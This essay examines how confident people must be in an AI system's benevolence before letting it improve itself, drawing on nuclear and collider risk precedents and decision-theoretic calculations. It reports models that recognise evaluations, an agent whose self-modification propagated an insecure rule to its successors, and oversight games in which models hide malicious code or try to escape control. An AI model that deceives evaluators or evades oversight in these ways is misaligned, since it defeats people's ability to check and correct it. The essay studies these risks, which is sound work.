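# How confident must we be in an AI system before letting it improve itself?

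## What the decision is and what a confidence bar measures

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system designs and builds a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. For decades it was mostly a thought experiment. In 2026 several leading AI companies describe it as near, and OpenAI has conceded that it has not yet found a safe way to reach full RSI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* People may therefore have to decide whether to let a particular system improve itself. That decision depends largely on whether the system is benevolent, meaning that its goals are good for people and stay good when it gains power. Nobody can be certain of this, so people have to choose a confidence bar, which is the lowest level of confidence in the system's benevolence at which they would permit self-improvement.

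### From Good's argument to weak and strong recursion

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument its most quoted form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The confidence bar concerns how sure we must be that this condition holds. Quotations of the passage often leave the condition out, as the one in Eliezer Yudkowsky's later analysis does.

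Good's premises imply a better successor, but they do not show that improvements will keep coming at the same rate. Suppose the first redesign makes a system 10 per cent more capable, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on. This recursive process never stops, yet the system's capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began. Which pattern real systems will follow is an empirical question, and there is little evidence so far. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed the experiments and found systems that retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but no demonstration of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

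A more exact definition comes from Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. They separate a system's way of doing its tasks (h), the choices that govern how it learns (B), and the procedure that revises those choices (U). One cycle of improvement, from t to t+1, then has two steps:

hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where A is learning under the choices Bₜ

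(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

Here E is new experience and F is feedback on earlier attempts. If an AI coding agent adopts a standing rule to run tests before it submits anything, h has changed. If it changes how it selects examples for its own training, B has changed. If it rewrites the procedure by which it revises those selection rules, and uses the new procedure from then on, U has changed. Only this last case is recursive self-improvement in their sense.

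The definition doesn't specify how much people take part, and Pu and colleagues allow that human approval may remain part of the process. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Other companies use it for any contribution by AI to improving models. People who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun.

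The newsletter Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI but writes it in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. For AI, this means that AI is one input to building better AI under human direction. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened.

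A confidence bar that makes sense for strong recursion would be far too strict for weak recursion. A rule that nobody may use a system to improve AI without near-certainty that the system is benevolent would cover a programmer who asks a chatbot to find a bug in training code. It would also have stopped ordinary work at AI companies years ago, since researchers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Under strong recursion, the outcome depends almost entirely on the model's goals. In these weaker cases it depends on them much less, because a person can look at the code, test it and decide what to keep.

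The newest figures show weak recursion on a large scale. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times faster since October 2025 and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR also judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training.

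The line between the two kinds may be hard to find in practice. Hyperdimensional distinguishes them by who specifies the tasks, and says that human researchers and managers very often do. But by Anthropic's own count, its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and people probably can't review that much code as carefully as before. They could keep the formal right to approve each step but lose the ability to judge what they approve. The model's goals would then start to matter as they do under strong recursion. A confidence bar has to apply before that happens, so somebody has to notice the change coming.

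### Why this step stands apart

Companies release AI models all the time without near-certainty about their goals. Self-improvement is different partly because a fault in one system can pass to the systems it builds. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a program in which one agent modifies a second agent that performs tasks, and also modifies its own method of making modifications. Roesner and Kohno planted tasks that used self-signed security certificates. In response, the modifying agent added a permanent instruction to skip the check that a web connection is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

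An instruction about certificates is very different from a value, and the experimenters caused the fault deliberately. Still, clean feedback afterwards did not remove it, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that later rounds will repair earlier mistakes. A system could lose good values in the same way. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, adds that each new AI might have the job of refining the definition of "better" that people or machines use to choose its successor. After a few generations, the descendants could differ greatly from the system that people originally examined.

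Faster AI development makes mistakes harder to correct. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that if a model takes over much of the coding and experimenting, the next model arrives sooner and takes over more, so each round leaves less time to verify a system before it helps to build the next. OpenAI warned in 2023 that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react". Forecasts of the size of such a burst vary widely. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites research based on interviews with AI researchers in which the speed-up ranges from a factor of two to a factor of 20, and Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research has suggested that a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year is possible. That range is too wide to be much help in planning, but even a twofold speed-up matters. If a new model arrives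 every six months instead of every year, a six-month safety study ends just as the model it examined goes out of date.

The step may also be irreversible, though much self-modification is not. Researchers at six US universities recently let a model with 27 billion weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) edit some of its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model submitted three edits in eight reported sessions and withdrew the other five, and the best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. Three smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves. None of this did lasting harm, because every session started again from the original weights. The researchers still want a person to approve every model produced this way.

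If a system is far more capable than people, we might not be able to start again. Zittrain thinks that ways of reversing course might exist, but that people might not want to give up the advances they would lose, and that a superintelligence could in any case outwit those who tried. He also concedes to sceptics that anything one proves about superintelligence "by definition" may assume its own conclusion. Irreversibility is therefore not an established fact, but the possibility is enough to change the decision. An irreversible step needs most of its evidence in advance, because we can't set a low bar, watch what happens and go back, as we could with a reversible one.

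### Confidence, risk and evidence

Benevolence overlaps with alignment, the more common term in the field. Pu and colleagues describe a system as value-aligned if its objectives and behaviour respect relevant human goals, values and constraints, rather than merely maximise a specified reward. Many people also use "alignment" to mean doing what the developer intends. In that sense, a system that faithfully serves a developer with bad intentions is aligned but not benevolent. Corrigibility is a separate property, which a system has if it cooperates when authorised people correct it, modify it or shut it down. If people could be sure that a system was corrigible and would stay so, they could accept more doubt about its values, because they could correct it if those values turned out to be bad.

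They chiefly fear an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody can count how often self-improving AI causes such a catastrophe, the way an insurer counts house fires, because the first one would leave no one in a position to keep counting and correcting. Any probability given for it is therefore a credence, a number for how strongly someone believes a claim, rather than a measured frequency. Credences can be well or badly founded, and people bet and buy insurance on them every day, but two informed people can hold very different ones without either making an arithmetic error.

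Acceptable risk is the greatest probability of catastrophe at which one would still go ahead. If every failure of benevolence counts as a catastrophe, it equals one minus the confidence bar, so a bar of 99 per cent means an acceptable risk of 1 per cent. A risk budget is the total probability of failure that one allows over a series of decisions. AI companies tend to use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. A system may reach such a threshold whatever its goals are. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model at the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. That rating by itself does not show whether the model is benevolent.

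A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Colleagues can check its reasoning for weak steps, which they can't do if an engineer reports only a credence, such as being 99 per cent sure that the system is safe.

### What "99 per cent confident" leaves open

Suppose a company's board has set the confidence bar at 99 per cent and its chief scientist reports that she is 99 per cent confident in a new model. The board cannot know whether the model meets the bar until she has specified four things.

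She has to say what she is confident of. If she means that the model behaved well in 99 of 100 test tasks, she has given a frequency in tests, not a credence about its goals. If she means that she is 99 per cent confident the model is benevolent today, the risk of catastrophe could still be well above 1 per cent. Suppose she also sees a 5 per cent chance that a benevolent model would build a successor with bad goals by mistake, and expects half of all systems with bad goals to cause a catastrophe. The risk from the model itself is then 0.5 per cent (0.01 × 0.5), and a faulty successor adds about 2.5 per cent (0.99 × 0.05 × 0.5), for a total close to 3 per cent.

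She also has to say whether the figure applies to one modification, one model, one year of operation or the whole process. If each modification has an independent 99 per cent chance of going well, the chance that 100 modifications all go well is only about 37 per cent. Pu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between claims about a single update, about successors that inherit the update, and about changes to the improvement mechanism itself, and each needs its own evidence.

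A bar of 99 per cent also leaves open whose judgement counts. If the chief scientist is at 99 per cent and her deputy is at 80, the board still has to decide which of them to follow, or whether to average the two. Outsiders may be unable to form a view at all. For example, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal, as 80,000 Hours notes. Someone with a financial interest in going ahead may also reach 99 per cent sooner than someone without one.

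Finally, whether a risk of 1 per cent is high or low depends on the alternative. Going ahead now looks reckless if the company could wait two years at almost no risk and use the time to cut the figure to 0.1 per cent. But if a careless rival would otherwise take the same step at a risk of 5 per cent, and going first would prevent that, going ahead at 1 per cent looks like a reduction in risk. Waiting can also be dangerous. Good wrote that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", and anyone who believes that will set a lower bar than someone who thinks humanity can safely wait.

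A complete version of the chief scientist's statement might say that the board and two outside evaluators are each at least 99 per cent confident that neither this model nor any of its descendants will cause an existential catastrophe, and that they judge this risk lower than that of a two-year delay. This version is harder to misread but also much harder to support, partly because of the quality of the evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when testers were evaluating it, and a system that can tell a test from real use might pass the test without having the goals the testers hoped to find.

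People have had to set limits on catastrophic risk for a bomb test, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and some have now tried to set them for AI. Their attempts bear on how high the confidence bar for self-improvement should be, whether it can be a number, and whether anyone could tell that a system had met it.

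## The odds quoted for the Trinity test and for particle colliders

The most famous numerical threshold for an experiment that might end the world dates from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Chicago laboratory, reportedly said he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had come out above three in a million. That amounts to requiring 99.9997 per cent confidence that the Earth would survive. The physicists who did the calculation never produced such a number, which weakens the threshold as a precedent for self-improving AI.

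### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942 about eight physicists were working on the theory of the atomic bomb at Berkeley when one of them, Edward Teller, asked what a nuclear explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen reacted too, spreading the reaction around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, worked through the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

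Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss is radiation from electrons in the hot air, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The physicists calculated both rates at each temperature and compared them.

Nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, namely that two nuclei react whenever they touch and that every reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the temperature rose and was small near a hundred billion degrees, but they thought a bomb could hardly heat the air that far, because it would need a volume of more than 1,000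 cubic metres. Even then, radiation leaving such a large hot region would collide with electrons and carry off still more energy, through an effect that Compton himself had discovered.

They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but acknowledged a "distant probability" that some more complicated kind of burning might sustain itself. They wrote that the complexity of the argument and the lack of a satisfactory experimental basis made "further work on the subject highly desirable". In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) likens this sentence to a caveat that OpenAI published with GPT-4, and stresses that the people in charge of the first bomb test, Trinity, did not know that ignition was impossible. The dates complicate his account, because the report is dated August 1946, 13 months after Trinity. Bethe maintained that the matter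 was absolutely clear before the test. Still, if the experimental basis was unsatisfactory in 1946, it was no better when the test took place.

Physicists later did the further work, which Batzel (1975), director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, summarised for the US government in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*. By then experimenters had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react near the relevant energies. Batzel's staff also simulated a 375-megaton explosion, several times larger than any bomb ever tested, and assumed reaction rates far above the measured ones. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the explosion's energy. Batzel called ignition of the air or the sea "completely impossible".

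### Where "three in a million" came from

The figure comes from a magazine feature that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in March 1959, after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Buck wrote that Compton told her he would not proceed if calculation proved that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. She added that "calculation proved the figures slightly less", and so the project went on. Her account therefore contains both an acceptable risk and an estimate of the actual risk.

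In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure of slightly less than three in a million in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe wrote a rebuttal, saying that there had never been such a probability because ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe had earlier been a little more guarded when, according to *Time*, he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

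The physicist Adrian Kent examined the figure decades later in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He points out that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gave no probability of catastrophe and no results from which anyone could derive one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe called it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent doubts that Buck invented it, because Compton never corrected her, even though she had in effect told a large readership that he had gambled with the future of humanity.

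Kent's reading seems the most plausible. Compton probably did name a figure, but there was no calculation behind it. Bethe said that Compton had not seen either his work or Konopinski's, which would explain why Compton was still worried. The number is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger, but it may still reflect the risk a senior decision-maker thought acceptable in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton was weighing that against the possibility that Germany would get the bomb first, and he told Buck that even Nazi rule would be better than ending humanity. Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test, so the main reason for accepting any such risk was gone, but there is no record of anyone lowering the limit on acceptable risk.

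Later writers have not copied the number reliably. The addendum to Horgan's interview gives it as one in three million, and a 2025 paper on AI oversight gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as large.

### What cosmic rays could prove about colliders

Around 1999, members of the public began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States that smashes gold nuclei together. The main fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that contain a third type of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet might absorb nucleus after nucleus until it had converted the whole Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen, as well as an argument from observation that seemed to need less theory.

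Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Suppose these natural collisions outnumber the collider's planned ones by 100,000 to one, and every collision of either kind carries the same tiny chance of disaster. If the collider's total risk were one in 100,000, we would expect about one disaster on the Moon so far. A much higher risk would make the Moon's survival very surprising, so we can set an upper bound at around one in 100,000. Busza and colleagues obtained this bound for ten years of RHIC on their most cautious assumptions, and two in 100 billion on their least cautious. Dar and colleagues instead used the rate at which stars explode, and their main bound was one in 50 million.

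A bound of this kind is a limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. The true risk may well be zero, and Kent says that it is if current theory is right, but the evidence can't exclude a risk as high as the bound. Kent notes that if the risk were exactly one in 100,000, the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving. The conventional 95 per cent confidence requires a bound about three times as high.

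The bounds also depend on some theory. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would usually be moving fast and might pass through the Moon without reacting, while a collider could produce slow ones. Dar and colleagues avoided this problem by considering strangelets that form in open space and later end up inside stars. But *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a separate paper in which Kent pointed out that strangelets might last between a millionth of a second and a million years. Strangelets made in a collider could then destroy the Earth, even though almost none of those made in space would survive long enough for astronomers to see any effect.

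### Kent's demand for a bar set in advance

Kent mainly objected that nobody had decided beforehand what risk would be acceptable. Busza and colleagues first wrote that their weaker bounds, then about one in 10,000 and one in 50,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". Dar and colleagues wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, although if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, the expected number of times it would destroy the Earth in that period would be about one. After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues withdrew their reassurance and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. Kent wrote that the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the strength of the original version of their paper, and that he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

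To show what the bounds meant, Kent multiplied them by the world population, then about six billion. A bound of one in 50 million gives 120 expected deaths, and one in 100,000 gives 60,000. He argued that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people. The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd", but it is hard to take the size of a disaster into account without some step like it.

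Kent then derived a risk limit from existing policy. British rules for nuclear waste set a limit of one in a million per year on the risk of an accident that might kill about five people. Killing six billion people is about a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be around 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a thousand trillion. Counting future generations would lower it to 10⁻²². Kent conceded that benefits might justify a higher limit, though he thought they could never make the risk negligible. He was more critical of the "asteroid test", which treats a new danger as acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. He compared this to an industry justifying 10,000 deaths a year on the grounds that everyone dies of something.

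The figure of 10⁻¹⁵ is probably too strict to guide any decision about AI, since it would forbid steps that make people much safer overall. Kent's advice about procedure is easier to adopt. He wanted people to agree on the acceptable risk in advance and to involve experts with no stake in the experiment. A company that estimates the risk of its own system and only then decides that this risk is acceptable repeats what happened at Brookhaven.

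The same fears returned in 2008 with the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, this time mostly about black holes. Giddings and Mangano replied with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that any tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should at least keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced black holes that became trapped in the Earth and stars. If black holes were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. They published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

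### The chance that the argument is wrong

It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of anything. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explained what is wrong with such figures. When experts calculate a very low risk, they give the probability of disaster on the condition that their own argument is sound. To get the probability that we actually care about, we also have to include the possibility that it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the safety argument is sound, then

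P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times what the experts calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the experts' figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change the total.

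The formula also explains part of the disagreement between Bethe and Dudley. Bethe's "simply impossible" means that the risk is zero if the physics is right, so P(X|A) = 0. A decision-maker in 1945 needed to know P(X), which could be above zero even though Bethe had made no mistake. The formula doesn't justify Compton's number, since nobody had estimated the other terms either.

Ord and colleagues think that one in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that a paper has a serious flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The paper by Dar and colleagues took about 30 steps to reach its bound. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance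 of being wrong. Weapons designers at Los Alamos made a mistake of this kind in 1954, when they predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because their model ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman.

The arguments for collider safety also had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to observe it if it had been destroyed. They corrected the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that before finding it.

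Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though no one can prove that dropping a pencil, for example, won't end the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, they say, and not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and that we should take the experts' estimate of one in a billion at face value, the combined estimate would still be about one in ten million.

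The weakest part of the method is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and only a one in 10,000 chance that the argument was flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. Someone who finds the idea of planet-destroying particles far-fetched could reasonably choose a much lower number, and the formula gives no grounds for rejecting it.

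### What this does to near-certainty about an AI

If a safety argument turns out to be wrong, the remaining chance of disaster is harder to dismiss for an AI than for a collider. Most physicists had little reason to fear the collider experiment anyway, but an AI wrongly judged benevolent would be a powerful system whose goals we don't know, which some leading researchers consider very dangerous. Suppose a safety case has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw alone then adds a risk of one in 1,000.

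| Risk according to the safety case | Confidence claimed | Risk after allowing for flaws | Confidence left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a million | 99.9999% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999999% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The chance that the argument is flawed barely affects a bar of 90 or 99 per cent. Above 99.9 per cent, the reliability of the argument limits how confident we can be, whatever figure is claimed. To support Compton's figure of three in a million under the same assumption about catastrophe, a company would need a safety case with less than a one in 30,000 chance of a serious flaw. No one has a track record of AI safety cases that could show reliability anywhere near that.

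Several independent arguments for safety would help, as they did for the LHC. If three independent arguments each had a 1 per cent chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases. But tests of a system's behaviour, inspection of its internal workings and a careful training method may all depend on the same assumption, for example that the system isn't hiding its goals. If that assumption has a one in 1,000 chance of being false, the arguments that depend on it have at least a one in 1,000 chance of all failing together, however many there are.

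The formula also works against extreme pessimism. Someone who concludes from a long chain of reasoning that catastrophe is 99.9999 per cent certain has to allow for a flaw in that chain, and doing so lowers the estimate.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and other researchers have tried to turn Compton's figure into a measure for AI. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the Compton constant as the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. The researchers want to estimate it from experiments in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one.

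Engels and colleagues set language models against each other in four games. One side, the Guard, tries to keep control, and the other, Houdini, tries to get around it. In one game, Houdini hides malicious behaviour in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, Houdini tries to escape from a fictional AI company. The other two are a debate before a judge and the party game Mafia. The researchers used the results to give each model a chess-style rating, and fitted lines to show how skill at each game grows with general ability. They then calculated how well oversight would work in a chain, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. This resembles recursive self-improvement with a check at each generation.

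When the final system was 400 rating points above the first overseer, a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to win ten games out of 11, oversight succeeded about 52 per cent of the time in the debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent of the time in the other three games. The debate result is close to chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. These figures would imply a Compton constant between roughly 50 and 90 per cent, but Engels and colleagues don't take them literally. The models played an escaping AI only because a prompt told them to, the games were simple, and the calculation treats each step in the chain as independent. Engels and colleagues present the work as a first step, and say that more realistic versions of the games could provide an estimate.

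The name suggests a closer parallel with physics than there is. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had a theory of how ignition would have to happen. They knew which quantities mattered, and when they assumed something close to the worst case for the rate they couldn't measure, they still found that the reaction died out. There is no comparable theory of how training produces an AI system's goals, or of what the worst case would be. The scaling laws, the best-established regularities in AI, predict how a model's performance improves with more computation, and have held over six orders of magnitude in model size. But they don't predict a model's motives, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as empirical regularities, "not mathematical guarantees". There is also no equivalent of the evidence from cosmic rays, because there is no natural record, over billions of years,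 of what self-improving AI systems do. Unlike nitrogen nuclei, an AI system might also behave differently when it is being tested.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) treats the lack of objective probabilities for AI as a difference of degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers have to use rough expert judgement when they have nothing better. This is a good reason not to ignore the risk until someone can calculate it. But while rough judgement might distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 20 per cent, it can't distinguish three in a million from three in 100,000. Physicists could test the doubts about Trinity by measuring how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, and the measurements supported the original conclusion. Nobody has yet identified a quantity that could be measured to test doubts about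 an AI's motives.

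## How much risk the benefits could justify: from 2 per cent to 97 per cent

Compton's limit for the first bomb test and Kent's limits for colliders mostly concern how bad a disaster would be. Letting an AI system improve itself could also bring great benefits, and people who expect more from it can reasonably accept more risk. Several writers have calculated how much risk the benefits would justify, and their figures run from about 1 per cent to 97 per cent. Their calculations are similar, though, and most of the gap comes from a few assumptions.

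### The break-even rule

Let p be our confidence that a system is benevolent. To keep things simple, assume that a benevolent system brings success and any other system brings catastrophe. Compared with not going ahead, success gains B and failure loses L. Going ahead has the better expected result if

pB > (1 − p)L

which is the same as

p > L/(L + B)

The right-hand side is the confidence bar, and the acceptable risk is the remainder, B/(L + B). The bar is 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, and 99 per cent if the loss is 99 times the gain.

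Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. If the passengers each have 40 years left to live, the loss is about 4.2 million times the gain, so the jump makes sense only if the risk is below one in 4.2 million. A risk of 1 per cent is about 40,000 times too high. By contrast, a patient who has one year to live, and would live for ten if an operation succeeded, breaks even at a 90 per cent risk of dying in the operation, because the possible gain is nine years and the possible loss is one.

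The patient can reasonably accept more risk than the passengers because the patient's alternative is much worse. For AI, too, B and L depend on how the world would fare without the system, and on whether people could build a safer one later. The rule also assumes that we should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. Not everyone accepts this, particularly when the probabilities are tiny.

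### Aaronson's 2 per cent

Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, introduced the "Faust parameter" in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post from February 2023. A person's Faust parameter is the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those questions have answers. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

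By the break-even rule, someone with that limit values the answers at one forty-ninth of everything that a catastrophe would destroy. That is a high value to place on a theory of quantum gravity or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers), which are among his examples. He didn't derive the figure from anything, and he said that curiosity and wonder were a central part of his reason for wanting such systems to exist. He also made the more practical argument that stopping a frightening technology can do harm too, and that the harm may take decades to show. Campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure that they were protecting the world, but in his view they mainly made nuclear energy more expensive, so the world burned more fossil fuels.

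A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that the 2 per cent was not his estimate of the actual danger, as some readers had thought. But the estimate he did give was also about 2 per cent, for the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from any cause, including nuclear war and climate change, far above 2 per cent. He therefore favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

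In this argument, unlike the one about great questions, the benefit is survival itself, so the gain and the loss are equally large and we only have to compare their probabilities. The 2 per cent limit no longer matters. Anyone who reasons this way should accept a 10 per cent risk from AI if AI has an 11 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise happen.

Häggström agrees that people have to judge for themselves what risk is tolerable, but he declines to give a figure. He says only that the tolerable risk is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present danger from AI, which he puts at 10 per cent or more. He also warns against applying 2 per cent separately to each new model, since the risks would add up over many releases.

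Häggström also considers a much lower limit of one in a million. With eight billion people alive, a one in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he doesn't rest his case on this calculation, because it multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists disagree about when that is valid. Pascal's wager does the same, with even a slight chance of an infinite reward outweighing everything else. If we also count future people, of whom there could be 10¹⁶ on Earth by one conservative estimate, the same risk amounts to ten billion expected deaths. On the largest estimates, which include people living throughout space, even a risk of 10⁻³⁰ amounts to trillions. Häggström thinks the chance that crossing a street sets off a global catastrophe is greater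 than 10⁻³⁰, so anyone who took these calculations literally could never leave the house.

He doesn't need them anyway. If the danger is above 10 per cent, the argument doesn't involve tiny probabilities, and the case against going ahead is as ordinary as the case against jumping the bridge. The dispute is then about whether the danger is that high and what people would get in return.

### Bostrom's 97 per cent

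The highest figure comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers whether to launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, which many expect strong recursion to produce. He thinks launching one is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas everyone alive today will die unless medicine improves enormously. About 170,000 people die every day, so the 8,000 deaths expected from a one in a million risk of killing everyone equal the number of people who already die in a little over an hour.

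In his simplest model, people either launch now or never launch. If they never do, the average person has about 40 years left, which is the global life expectancy at birth of 73 minus a median age of just over 30. If they launch and succeed, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy young adults in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying each year, and at that constant rate a person would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch fails, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

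(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

This is the break-even rule with a loss of 40 years and a gain of 1,360, which puts the confidence bar at just under 3 per cent.

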